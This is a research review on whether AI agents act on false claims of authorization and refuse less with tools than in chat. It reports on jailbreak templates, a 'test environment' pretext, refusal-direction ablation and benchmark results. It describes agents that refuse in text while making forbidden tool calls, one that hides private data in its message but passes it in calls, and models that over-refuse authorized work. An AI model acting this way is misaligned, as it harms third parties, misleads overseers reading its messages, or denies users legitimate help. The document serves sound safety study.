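# Evidence on whether AI agents act on false claims of authorization

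## What a false authorization claim is and how its effect is measured

A false authorization claim is an untrue statement, made to an AI system, that someone has permission for an action. For example, a user might ask an AI agent to test a company's login page for weaknesses and say that they work for the company. If that is true, the user wants a penetration test, which is an attack on a computer system that its owner has approved in order to find weaknesses. Otherwise, the user wants help with a break-in, though the technical work may be identical. Researchers have therefore begun to study how agents respond to such requests, and whether they accept the claim more readily than the same models do in ordinary chat.

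### Agents, tool calls and refusal training

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser, a command line or an email account. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that gives the tool's name and the values to use, and the software around the model executes it. In the login example, one tool call might fetch the page and a later one might submit a username and password. The software passes each result back to the model, which then writes the next call. In chat, the model can only write an answer, and a person has to act on it.

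An authorization claim can appear in the system prompt or in a user's message. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation, written by whoever deploys the model, such as a company that sells a coding assistant. The model's developer may want it to give different weight to claims from these two sources. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, tells Claude to treat the deploying company much like a fairly trusted employer, and the user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public.

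Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests, mostly through examples of written answers. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) point out that a model trained this way has learned to refuse in text, and that this behavior may not carry over to its tool calls. An authorization claim adds another difficulty, because whether the request is harmful then depends on a fact outside the conversation.

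### Why the claim is hard to judge

An honest employee and an impostor can send exactly the same message, and a model with no other evidence cannot tell them apart. If it complies with the message 60% of the time, it helps 60% of each group. If the developer trains it to comply only 10% of the time, it refuses 90% of each group. Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal, and in this case the model cannot refuse more impostors without also refusing more honest employees.

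Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026), in *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, describe the same dilemma in security work, where a coding agent refused a request from a self-described Wikipedia engineer because it could not verify the authorization. They argue that agents would soon be useless to security professionals if they refused all testing of live systems, but would help attackers if they complied without verification.

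Questioning a user does little to verify a claim of authorization. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five models that the user was one of their developers, and all five rejected the unsupported claim. When then asked to devise a test of the claim, Claude declined, and ChatGPT wrote questions but said that good answers would show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama wrote questions, graded the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the only new evidence was more text. Abbas and Xu conclude that proof of identity has to come from outside the conversation, for example from a login session verified by other software.

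They also separate identity from permission. When asked, Qwen and Mistral answered that the new status unlocked nothing. A model's description of its own behavior is weaker evidence than a refused request would be. But the distinction between identity and permission also matters in the login example, because a real employee may have no authority to order a penetration test.

What should a model do when it has only the words? Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 different users who all send the same message, and choosing the response that works best across all of them. Some tasks are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if one sender in a million could use them to hurt others. Others are fine even if most senders mean ill, because the possible harm is small or the benefit to everyone else is large. One can write the idea as an inequality. Let q be the share of senders who are lying,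 B the benefit of helping an honest sender and H the harm of helping a liar. Complying is the better policy when

(1 − q)B > qH

If one in every 1,000 people who claim authorization is lying, refusing them all is better only when the harm from helping the liar is more than 999 times the benefit of helping an honest person. Anthropic accepts that in such cases the model will also refuse honest people.

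Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, that people discover which claims work and tell each other. In the inequality, q therefore rises once a claim is known to succeed. Mowshowitz would trust only signals that are hard to fake, such as a long chat history that fits the user's claimed profession, and wants a rule that still works when users largely know what it is. This seems right, and it counts especially against claims like the one in the login example, which takes one sentence to write.

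Unlike a chatbot, an agent can look at the target. Jones and colleagues observe that models commonly decide based on the web address in the request, which can mislead in both directions. An address that looks like a famous public site may lead to a test copy on the user's own machine, and one that looks like the user's own machine may lead to somebody else's live server. The researchers propose that agents inspect the target before deciding. Inspection can distinguish a practice server from a hospital's real website, but it helps less in the login example, where the employee and the impostor name the same live site and only some sign from the owner would tell them apart.

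*AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tests how much honest users lose when such evidence is available. It uses variants of the same simulated task that keep the tools and workflow but independently change how risky the task looks and whether it is permitted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorized actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorized tasks that looked risky. Some of that shortfall could be lack of skill, but a comparison of two Qwen models makes caution the likelier cause in at least one model family. Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the risky-looking authorized tasks, while a variant labeled "Uncensored" completed 90.2%. The variant also blocked only 66.4% of the unauthorized actions, compared with 97.4% for the ordinary version. The tradeoff varies between models. Kimi K3 blocked as many unauthorized actions as GPT-5.5 but completed 58.7% of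 the authorized tasks, about twice as many.

### The four-cell comparison

When an agent complies with a harmful request that comes with a false claim of permission, the claim may have persuaded it. The agent may also have been ready to comply without the claim, or the model may be just as easy to persuade in chat. Telling these possibilities apart requires testing one model on one task under four conditions: in chat and as an agent, each with and without the claim. Each test measures the compliance rate, which is the share of trials in which the model attempts or completes the task. The numbers in this table are invented.

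| | Without the claim | With the claim | Claim effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| Agent | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
| Setting effect | 30 points | 60 points | Interaction: 30 points |

The claim effect is the compliance rate with the claim minus the rate without it. The setting effect is the model's compliance rate as an agent minus its rate in chat. The interaction is the claim effect as an agent minus the claim effect in chat, here 35 − 5 = 30 percentage points. Subtracting the setting effect without the claim from the setting effect with it gives the same result, 60 − 30 = 30. If the interaction were zero, the model might still comply more as an agent than in chat, but the claim would change compliance by the same amount in both settings.

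A study that leaves out cells can answer only part of this question. An experimenter who tests only agents, always with the claim, would report 75% and could easily attribute all of it to the claim, although 40% of trials would have had the same result without it. Adding a control condition, which is the same test without the factor under study (here, the claim), gives a claim effect of 35 points but no comparison with chat. An experimenter who compares chat with agents, always with the claim, gets a difference of 60 points, half of which is unrelated to authorization.

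Even with all four cells, the result can be misread. If an agent already complies in 97% of trials, a claim can add at most three points, so a small claim effect may mean that there was little refusal left to remove. The contrast between chat and agents also depends on the scale used. In the invented table, the claim adds 5 points to compliance in chat and 35 in agents, but the difference looks much smaller as ratios, 1.5 in chat and about 1.9 in agents. The claim effect can also be negative. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of security defenders' requests in chat, found that requests with explicit statements of authorization were refused more often.

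The interaction also takes many trials to measure precisely, because its estimate combines the sampling errors of all four rates. With 100 independent trials in each cell, the 30-point interaction in the invented example would have a 95% margin of error of about 16 points. With 20 trials per cell, the margin would be about 35 points, and the experimenter could not rule out an interaction of zero.

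Comparing settings also requires keeping the request the same. Gupta and colleagues wrote matched versions of each request, but their chat versions don't mention tools, while the agent versions name specific ones, so the wording could explain part of any difference between the two. The four cells also contain only harmful tasks. To measure how much a stricter model hinders honest users, an experimenter has to add authorized tasks, as Yang and colleagues did.

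### Refusal, attempt and completion

Studies define compliance differently. Some count a run as compliant if the agent never refuses in words. Others require an attempted action, meaning a tool call that would do the forbidden thing, and still others require a completed harmful task.

The absence of a refusal is a poor guide to harm. *TACT-Bench* (2026), which tests tool-using agents in adversarial conversations, examined a sample of 100 runs that ended safely, and its judge model found an explicit refusal in 58. The benchmark does not count confusion, silent non-compliance, a failed execution or a bare handover to a human as refusals. A study that treated every non-refusal as compliance would have scored the other 42 runs as failures.

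The opposite error is possible too, since an agent can refuse after it has acted. Partly for this reason, *AgentHarm* (2024), a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks, has two scores. *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (2026), which uses the benchmark, describes them as a harm score from 0 to 1 for how well the agent carried out the task, and a refusal flag that a judge model sets if a refusal appears anywhere in the run, even after several tool calls. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) explain in *Mind the GAP* that two separate averages still don't show how often an agent did both in the same run. If a model refuses in 40% of runs and completes the task in 50%, it may have done both in no runs or in as many as 40% of them, so the overlap has to be counted directly.

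Cartagena and Teixeira score attempts, recording a forbidden tool call before any safeguard can block it. This measure comes closest to the behavior that refusal training would have to change. But a model can have a low count of attempts merely because it seldom uses its tools. Command R 7B, a small model that Gupta and colleagues tested, made a tool call on 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools less often than Llama-3.1-70B on harmless requests, 40% compared with 83%.

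The definition of "attempted" needs checking in each study. In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) run each task three times and count it as attempted if, in at least one run, the agent proceeds without an explicit refusal. An agent that has a 60% chance of refusing each run, independently of the others, would get an attempted rate of 1 − 0.6³, or 78%.

Completion is the outcome that matters to a victim, but it depends on both the agent's willingness and its skill. *SafeArena* (2025), a benchmark of harmful web tasks, counted refusals separately and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused more than half of the tasks that users gave it directly, which helps explain why it completed fewer than other models. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents, pairs a risky task with a companion version to show whether the agent can do the work. The companion version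 may include permission that the risky one lacks. *AgentHarm* reports scores for the runs without a refusal. With a stock jailbreak template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it did not refuse, nearly the same as its 82% on harmless ones. Its much lower overall harm score without the template therefore came largely from refusals, not from a lack of skill.

The result of the four-cell comparison can depend on whether the experimenter counts attempts or completed tasks. Suppose the invented agent rates of 40% and 75% are for attempts, and half of the attempts succeed. Counting completed tasks would give 20% and 37.5%. The claim effect in agents would drop from 35 points to 17.5, and the interaction from 30 to 12.5 if the chat figures stayed the same, even though the agent was just as willing to act on the claim.

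## Early comparisons of the same model in chat and as an agent

In 2024, three groups of researchers tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also refuse them as agents. All three found that the models complied more often as agents. Almost none of the tests included an authorization claim, so the results show only the effect of running a model as an agent instead of in chat. The models are now outdated, but researchers still test newer models on two of the three task sets.

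### A hundred tasks for a browser agent

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Browser Agent Red teaming Toolkit (BrowserART), a set of 100 harmful tasks for agents that control a web browser. In 47 of them the agent has to write and spread harmful content, such as a defamatory post, and in the other 53 it has to take harmful actions on a website, such as repeatedly guessing someone's password. The researchers adapted 54 tasks from two existing collections of harmful chat requests and wrote the other 46.

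Every task has a chat version and a browser version. For example, a user in chat might ask for an email that persuades someone to reveal their social security number, and the browser version adds a name and an address to write to. The researchers changed the wording as little as possible, but they added details that an agent needs to work alone and turned some writing tasks into actions. A request to outline a plan, for instance, became a request to email or post the plan. They built 40 imitation websites for 77 of the tasks and let the agent use the real internet under human supervision for the rest.

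The agents ran in OpenHands, a general-purpose scaffold, for at most ten steps. GPT-4o judged most runs from the text the agent typed or the list of its actions. A run counted as compliance if the agent attempted the harm, even if it failed. The last column below gives the share of tasks that the agent attempted either when asked directly or under at least one of four attacks.

| Model | Chat | Browser agent | Setting effect | Agent, with attacks |
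|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 74% | 62 points | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8% | 67% | 59 points | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1% | 22% | 21 points | 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5% | 25% | 20 points | 74% |
| o1-mini | 5% | 24% | 19 points | 87% |
| o1-preview | 4% | 13% | 9 points | 66% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2% | 11% | 9 points | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2% | 10% | 8 points | 75% |

All eight models complied more often as agents than in chat, but the size of the increase varied greatly. In the browser, GPT-4o complied with most of the requests it had refused in chat, while Llama still refused most of the requests it had refused in chat.

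Kumar and colleagues tested two possible causes of the jump in compliance between chat and browser agents. To imitate the long inputs that agents receive, they put a Wikipedia page of about 25,000 tokens (word fragments) before each chat request, and only Gemini complied more. They also gave the models the browser wording and some dummy tools, without the browser scaffold, and compliance stayed close to the chat level. Something else about running as a browser agent must therefore explain most of the jump. They suspect that the models had received no safety training for this kind of use.

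Repeated chances to comply could also explain part of the difference between the chat and agent results. The logs show that in some runs the agent apologized and refused several times in a row, then took the forbidden action anyway, a pattern that Cartagena and Teixeira later studied in tool calls. The scaffold evidently kept prompting the model for a next step after a refusal, giving it up to ten chances to comply, compared with one in chat. Extra chances raise the measured rate, as they do when a study runs each task three times and counts an attempt in any run.

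The attacks came from earlier work on chat models. Two added a string of characters that an algorithm had found, one added a fixed opening text, and in the last, people rewrote the requests by hand. Rewriting worked best, leading GPT-4o's agent to attempt 98 of the 100 tasks. The opening text is the closest to a false authorization pretext, because it said that the agent was in a test environment where anything was allowed. It raised the share of tasks attempted from 74% to 94% for GPT-4o and from 25% to 48% for Gemini, but the share stayed at 11% for Claude 3 Opus. These increases do not exactly measure the effect of the claim, because the researchers tried each attack only on tasks that the agent had refused and added the new successes to the old ones, so the share could not fall.

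### Advice compared with action

Lermen, Dziemian and Pimpale (2024), in *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents*, found a larger difference in a smaller test. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 28 harmful tasks, such as offering a senator cryptocurrency to vote against a bill. As an agent, the model completed 18, refused 7 and failed at the other 3. When they asked it in chat how to do the same things, it refused all 28 times.

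Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 18 out of 28 and 0 out of 28, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 46% to 79% and 0% to about 12%. The bigger problem with having so few tasks is that the researchers chose them, and a different 28 might have given a very different rate. The scoring is also rough, because for some tasks the only evidence of success was the agent's own report. The result for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B is unclear. According to the text, it also completed 18 tasks, but according to a figure caption, it refused most of them.

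A bigger problem is that "do it" and "tell me how" are different requests. Someone who asks how to bribe a politician wants knowledge that they could use on many politicians, and such questions are standard examples of what a chat model should decline. The agent's task needs no special knowledge, because the senator, the amount and the account are given and the agent only has to send an email and a payment. The 18 completed tasks therefore mix the effect of the setting with the effect of the changed request. The result is still a good reason to worry, since acting is arguably worse than advising because it does the harm directly, and a model that won't advise should then certainly not act. Asking the model in chat to write the bribery email would have been a fairer comparison, and BrowserART's pairs come closer to it.

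### AgentHarm without an attack

The third study, *AgentHarm*, covers more kinds of harm. It has 110 handwritten tasks, ten in each of 11 categories such as fraud, cybercrime and harassment. Each task has four versions, with or without some of the details and with or without a hint about which tool to use first, for a total of 440. A task requires two to eight tools, all simulated. In one task, the user wants a fake passport. The search tool returns two invented sites, and the email tool returns a confirmation that the message was sent. Scoring software then checks that the agent called the tools in the right order and wrote to the right address, and a judge model is used only to check whether the email asks for the passport. An agent that meets only some of the conditions gets partial credit.

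Without any attack, Mistral Large 2 refused 1% of the harmful tasks (with a harm score of 82%), GPT-4o 49% (48%), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85% (14%) and Llama 3.1 8B 94% (3%). Llama 3.1 70B refused 70%, but it had refused only a quarter of the tasks that Lermen and colleagues gave it. The same model can look fairly safe or quite unsafe as an agent, depending on the tasks and the scaffold.

The designers also wrote chat versions of some tasks, which a model could answer in a single reply. GPT-4o refused 73% of the chat versions and 50% of the agent versions. For three Claude models, the gap was about 7 points. The designers say the comparison covered 76 tasks, but the published percentages fit a sample of 44, in which case 7 points is three tasks. All four models refused more often in chat, but for the Claude models the difference could be close to zero.

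AgentHarm's system prompt probably makes agents more likely to comply. It tells the agent to call all the necessary tools, to ask the user no follow-up questions, and to leave nothing to the user that it can do itself. The designers wanted to stop agents from failing for trivial reasons, such as telling the user to send an email themselves. But under this prompt, an agent that doubts whether a user may access an account can't ask who approved it, and has to either refuse or proceed.

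The designers did not report a run without this prompt, but they tested adding an instruction to refuse malicious or illegal requests. With that instruction, GPT-4o's refusals rose from 49% to 83%, and Mistral Large 2's from 1% to 33%. This short addition to the system prompt changed GPT-4o's refusal rate by more than the move from chat to agent did.

### Whether refusal training explains the gap

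All three groups suggested that refusal training carries over poorly from chat to agents. Their results could also have other explanations. The agent tasks are worded differently, the simulated tools may look harmless, and the instructions push the model to finish the job.

Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, separated some of these factors. They ran eight open models on AgentHarm tasks, changing the instructions around each task but not its text. In plain chat, the models refused 73% to nearly 100% of the tasks. A system prompt that encouraged tool use, with no tools available, made little difference. Refusals fell in all eight models once the relevant tools were visible, even though the researchers had told the models to answer in ordinary prose. When the researchers also directly ordered the models to make the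 tool call, refusal rates were 16 to 84 percentage points lower than in chat. Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 94% to 10%.

The wording of the task can't explain these drops, but pressure to act explains part of them. When the tools were visible, removing the system prompt's instruction to make tool calls raised refusal rates by 2 to 16 points, depending on the model. Without that instruction, visible tools still lowered refusals, which conflicts with what Kumar and colleagues found with dummy tools. They tested mostly large commercial models, while Rodríguez and colleagues tested open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the effect may depend on the model. A weakness of the later comparison is that a judge model scored the chat answers, while software looked for tool calls in the agent conditions.

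Simulated tools are harder to rule out as an explanation. A model that thinks it is being tested may comply because it expects no victim, in which case the setting effect partly measures how fake the setup looks. Fake results cannot explain the first tool call, which the model makes before any tool has returned anything, but the tools' names and descriptions could still reveal the test. Comparing BrowserART's 23 tasks on the real internet with its 77 on imitation sites would allow a rough check, though the two sets also involve different harms.

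Rodríguez and colleagues also found that the models' internal activity still distinguished harmful from harmless tasks when tools were present. The models therefore seem to detect the harm but have a higher threshold for refusing when they have tools.

The scaffold can suppress refusals that a model is capable of making. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 never refused a harmful task in a basic scaffold. When the scaffold added a safety-reasoning step and an option to refuse, both refused more than 90% of harmful tasks and still completed at least 93% of harmless ones. Only the scaffold changed, so a lack of refusal training cannot be the whole explanation for the missing refusals. However, GPT-5 evidently failed to do most of the harmful work in the basic scaffold, without anything that the researchers counted as a refusal. Wizwand's *Malicious behavior measurement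 on AgentHarm Harmful*, a page that collects published scores, lists it in that scaffold with no refusals and a harm score of only 11%.

Chiang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Why Are Web AI Agents More Vulnerable Than Standalone LLMs?*, likewise attribute the weakness of web agents to how they are built. They point to three features: scaffolds put the user's goal in the system prompt, where it may carry the authority of the deploying company; agents generate actions over many steps; and agents observe web pages.

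The early studies indicate that a model's refusals in chat are a poor guide to what it will do with tools, even when the text of the task stays the same. They don't establish that refusal training is at fault. Training in tool use might equally have taught the models to call whatever tool is available, and Rodríguez and colleagues state that they cannot tell which stage of training produced the gap. A developer would have to train copies of one model with and without examples of refusal in agent tasks, and compare them, to find out.

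### Scores of later models

Later AgentHarm scores do not show steady improvement. On Princeton's *AgentHarm Benchmark* leaderboard, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 refused 76% of harmful tasks, while a November 2024 version of GPT-4o refused 47%, about the same as its predecessor. The longest series from one developer comes from xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026). The percentages in this series are the share of harmful requests the model complied with when no attack was used.

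| Model | Date | Chat | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 0% | 14% |
| Grok 4 Fast, reasoning | September 2025 | 0% | 8% |
| Grok 4 Fast, non-reasoning | September 2025 | 0% | 10% |
| Grok 4.1, thinking | November 2025 | 7% | 14% |
| Grok 4.1, non-thinking | November 2025 | 5% | 4% |
| Grok 4.20 | April 2026 | 0% | 30% |

The difference between the two columns does not isolate the effect of the setting, because the chat figures come from xAI's own collection of several thousand requests in six languages. In a separate automated audit, xAI measured cooperation with misuse in both settings, and the models did not consistently cooperate more as agents. Grok 4 cooperated in 19% of chat cases and 16% of agent cases, Grok 4.1 in 33% and 24%, and Grok 4.20 in 14% and 18%. When the system prompt encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20's rate as an agent rose to 32%. xAI attributes this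 to the model being better at following system prompts, which is a concern if someone puts a false authorization claim in one. The contents list of xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (August 2026) has entries for refusals and jailbreaks but not for AgentHarm.

BrowserART has fewer published results. A blog post, *Browser agents are less safe than their underlying models* (2025), reports a test by the security company Invariant Labs. An agent completed 67 of the 100 tasks, and none after the company added outside filters. The post does not name the model, so the figure is little help in measuring progress.

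A recent result on different tasks goes against the early pattern. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), researchers put harmful requests to OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna directly and through a drug-research agent built on it. Explicit refusals fell from 46% for the model alone to 9% for the agent, much as they had in 2024. But the share of requests that produced a harmful result was 2.7% for the model and 1.3% for the agent.

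## Models that refuse in text but make the tool call

The early studies compared separate runs of a model in chat and as an agent. In 2026, several groups compared text and tool calls within a single run, and found agents that refused a request in text but still made the forbidden call. Some groups also searched the models' internal activity for a cause, and one trained models on written refusals to see whether their tool calls would change.

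### Refusals at the end of a run

Cartagena and Teixeira tested six models in six simulated workplaces, including a drug trial, a school and a law firm. In each workplace, the agent had four or five tools, some of which gave access to private data such as patient records, and received seven harmful requests. Software rules defined which tool calls were forbidden. They tested each request with two wordings, three system prompts and three levels of monitoring, and ran every combination three times per model, which gave 13,533 usable runs.

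They count a run as a GAP case if the agent attempted a forbidden call and its last message refused the request without revealing private data. Two rates follow from this count:

GAP rate = GAP cases ÷ all runs

conditional GAP rate = GAP cases ÷ runs that ended in a refusal

A model that never refuses has a GAP rate of zero, no matter how many forbidden calls it makes. The conditional rate is more useful to someone who monitors agents by reading their messages, because it measures how often an agent that refuses in text makes the call anyway.

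The neutral system prompt only told the agent to use its tools to help the user. The safety version added an instruction to check that an action was authorized before calling any tool, and the tool-encouraging version told the agent to call tools early and often. The table shows the share of runs with a forbidden call, with the GAP rate in parentheses.

| Model | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
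|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% (2%) | 5% (1%) | 26% (4%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 69% (21%) | 27% (7%) | 84% (28%) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67% (4%) | 43% (5%) | 76% (8%) |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 79% (4%) | 62% (7%) | 50% (1%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 70% (8%) | 36% (6%) | 75% (9%) |
| GLM-4.7 | 77% (7%) | 40% (4%) | 85% (8%) |

In most runs with a forbidden call, the agent did not refuse. GPT-5.2 was the most likely to refuse in text while attempting a forbidden call. With the tool-encouraging prompt, it attempted one in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused (79%), compared with 7% for Claude. The safety prompt lowered these rates to between 1% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek, but 219 GAP cases remained, including some from every model.

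Cartagena and Teixeira scored only the last message, which came after all the tool calls, so these figures do not show that the agents refused and acted at the same moment. An agent might have opened the records, seen what they contained and then declined to pass them on. In a real hospital, the tool call would still be a breach.

Blocked calls are a bigger problem for the headline rates. In a third of the runs, software blocked forbidden calls and sent the agent a denial, so the agent's final "refusal" may only have reported that denial. The published rates imply about 1,000 GAP cases, and Cartagena and Teixeira count 511 of them in the two thirds of runs without blocking. So GAP cases were about twice as common with blocking, at roughly 11% of runs compared with 6%. GPT-5.2's 79% includes runs with and without blocking.

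The safety prompt worked mainly by making agents use their tools less. GPT-5.2 made no tool call in 67% of runs with the safety prompt, up from 22% with the neutral one. When it did use a tool, it still attempted something forbidden in 85% of runs, compared with 89% under the neutral prompt. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that the agents were avoiding tools, not judging requests better, and they explain Claude's low rates in the same way. That seems too harsh, because in most of the workplaces any call to a tool that reads the data was forbidden, so an agent that correctly turned down a harmful request would often make no call at all. To tell which explanation is right, we would need to know how often Claude completed the legitimate requests. It made no forbidden call in 648 such runs, which fits both explanations.

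The agents' written reasoning suggests that they often recognized a problem and went ahead anyway. A keyword search, which the researchers call exploratory, found that Claude had noticed the risk in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs with blocking off. In another run, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it and resolved not to bypass security, but then requested four production credentials, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would decide whether the user had permission. The calls failed only because blocking was on in that run. GPT-5.2 sometimes masked private data in its message while putting the real values in its tool calls.

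### Refusals in the same response as the call

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) examine the response that contains the call, which avoids the problem of order. They gave seven open models (3 to 12 billion parameters) a tool that fetches a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests included the address of a relevant page and was paired with a harmless request to summarize the same page. The models fetched the page for 8% to 90% of the harmful requests and 95% to 100% of the harmless ones.

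In 33.6% of the calls made for a harmful request, the model also wrote a refusal in the same response. The share ranged from zero for Mistral 7B to 47% for Mistral Nemo 12B. The model hadn't yet seen the page, so new information from the tool can't explain the contradiction. However, fetching a page does little harm in itself, and an agent could fetch one and then decline to help. A judge model rated 74.5% of the answers that followed a call as harmful, on average across the seven models.

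When Mistral 7B made no tool call, it often did the opposite and answered the harmful request from memory. It fetched only 23 pages but gave a harmful answer to 67% of all requests. Counting only the answers that followed a tool call would have put that rate at 8%.

Some of these contradictions may be formatting errors. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B refused to open a privileged legal file, but offered to demonstrate how it would use the tool and wrote that it would not run the call. It then produced a complete tool call requesting the privileged content. The call may have been only an illustration, but software that executes tool calls would have run it.

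### Matched requests with and without tools

Cartagena and Teixeira gave the agent tools in every run, so their study has no chat condition, although Gupta and colleagues say it has one. Gupta and colleagues' own study does include a chat condition. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law, and half are harmful. Each harmful request has three versions: one in chat, one with tools, and one with tools and more pressure or a jailbreak-style framing. This gives 384 matched sets for each of five open models. The agent produces only one response, and the researchers check any tool calls in it without executing them.

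Their main measure is the share of requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe tool call in the matched version. In the table below, the two middle columns show averages over three system prompts. The last column shows how the share changed when a safety prompt replaced the neutral one, without added pressure.

| Model | Refused in chat | Then unsafe with tools | Then unsafe with tools and pressure | Neutral to safety prompt |
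|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 66% | 63% to 39% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 35% | 25% to 23% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 23% | 37% to 11% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 11% | 25% to 3% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 10% | 8% to 4% |

The 66% is the worst case, from one model under pressure. Added pressure mattered less than the presence of tools and the wording that came with them. Pressure raised the share in two models, left it unchanged in two and slightly lowered it in Gemma. The safety prompt helped all five models, though Mistral barely changed. Nawal and colleagues also found that warnings have a limited effect, as a safety warning combined with a tool description that discouraged unsafe calls cut the average rate of calls on harmful requests across six models from 57% to 43%, but Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose slightly.

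A refusal in chat still predicts something about the model's actions. Llama made an unsafe call on 28.9% of all harmful requests and on 22.9% of the 76% that it had refused in chat. If u is its rate on the requests it had not refused, then

0.289 = (0.76 × 0.229) + (0.24 × u)

which gives u = 0.48. Llama was therefore about half as likely to make an unsafe call if it had refused the chat version. For Qwen3-14B, the same calculation gives 62% for requests it had not refused and 52% for those it had, so its answer in chat was a much weaker guide.

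### The refusal direction

Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause in the models' internal activity. While a language model processes text, it holds a long list of numbers for each token and updates that list layer by layer. The researchers recorded the list, x, at the last token before the model began its answer. They averaged it over harmful chat requests and over harmless ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length 1:

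r = (m_harmful − m_harmless) ÷ ‖m_harmful − m_harmless‖

The result, r, is called the refusal direction. Multiplying x and r entry by entry and adding the products gives a single number that measures how strongly the pattern is present in a new request.

The name comes from a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and colleagues, who found that removing such a pattern suppressed refusals in chat models, while adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Because Gupta and colleagues compare harmful with harmless requests, their reading could reflect recognition of harm as well as the decision to refuse. To check this, they compared refused harmful requests with answered ones and got a similar direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.69 to 0.86 (identical directions score 1).

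The average reading was lower with tools in four of the five models and unchanged in Llama. A low reading also predicted an unsafe call. When one unsafe run and one safe run are picked at random, the unsafe run has the lower reading 76% to 86% of the time, depending on the model.

Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that written answers and tool calls depend on partly separate processes inside the model. Rodríguez and colleagues found evidence that the processing differs. In seven of their eight models, they identified the neurons (individual computing units) that contributed most to the signal for harm in chat, and those that contributed most when the model used tools. Switching off the chat neurons weakened the signal in chat more than switching off the tool neurons did, and the reverse was true for tool use.

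They also found that moving from chat to tools shifted the models' activity along the harm direction no more than along random directions. Tools may therefore not suppress the signal specifically, and the lower readings that Gupta and colleagues observed could reflect a general change in activity. Different models and wording could also explain the disagreement.

To test whether the weaker signal causes unsafe calls, Gupta and colleagues set the signal in each tool run to its value in the matching chat request. This reversed 13% of unsafe calls in Llama, 20% in Mistral, 24% in Qwen, 34% in Command R and 90% in Gemma, though Gemma had originally made unsafe calls on only 13% of the prompts. In most of the reversed cases, the model made no tool call rather than a safer one. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe.

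Rodríguez and colleagues found that models have a higher threshold for refusing when they use tools. This may explain why restoring the harmfulness reading to its chat level was not enough, since the reading could still fall below that threshold. Refusal rates differed most between chat and tool use for requests with lower harmfulness readings. For the third of requests with the lowest readings, the refusal rate was 43 to 98 percentage points higher in chat.

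The refusal direction may also be a poor way to control refusal in some models. Removing it in chat lowered refusals in Command R, Mistral and Llama, but raised them in Qwen and Gemma. Llama's average reading on this direction had not dropped with tools, so there was little to restore. Its 13% may mostly be the share of calls that would change after any disturbance to the model.

Nawal and colleagues did the opposite and pushed their models toward refusal along a similar direction. This reduced tool calls by 71 points in Mistral Nemo, 33 in Hermes 3 (a version of Llama 3.1 8B) and 6 in the standard Llama 3.1 8B, after they subtracted the effect of a random push. In Qwen2.5 7B it increased calls by 12 points. Written refusals and tool calls are therefore linked inside at least some models, but no single adjustment works for all of them. When Gupta and colleagues pushed Mistral 7B hard enough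 to remove nearly all its unsafe calls, it also lost about 90% of its tool calls on harmless requests.

Even when a model still refuses a request after being given tools, its refusal seems to be weaker than in chat. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both in chat and with tools, and ran an automated search for changes to the text that would break the refusal. Within 40 steps, the search broke all of Llama 3.1 70B's refusals with tools and none in chat. For Gemma 4 12B, it broke 20% with tools and none in chat. Judging by the percentages, they probably tested only about a dozen requests per model. If the weakness is general, a false claim of authorization should also work better on agents than in chat. However, the search looked for any text that would break a refusal, not for plausible reasons to comply, so the result may not apply to such claims.

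### Fine-tuning on written refusals alone

Nawal and colleagues also directly tested whether refusal training transfers to tool calls. They fine-tuned their seven models, giving each a short round of additional training on 160 examples. Half the examples paired a harmful request with a brief written refusal, and half paired a harmless instruction with a normal answer. None of the examples mentioned tools, and none of the harmful requests appeared in the later test.

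| Model | Calls on harmful requests, before | After | Calls on harmless requests, after |
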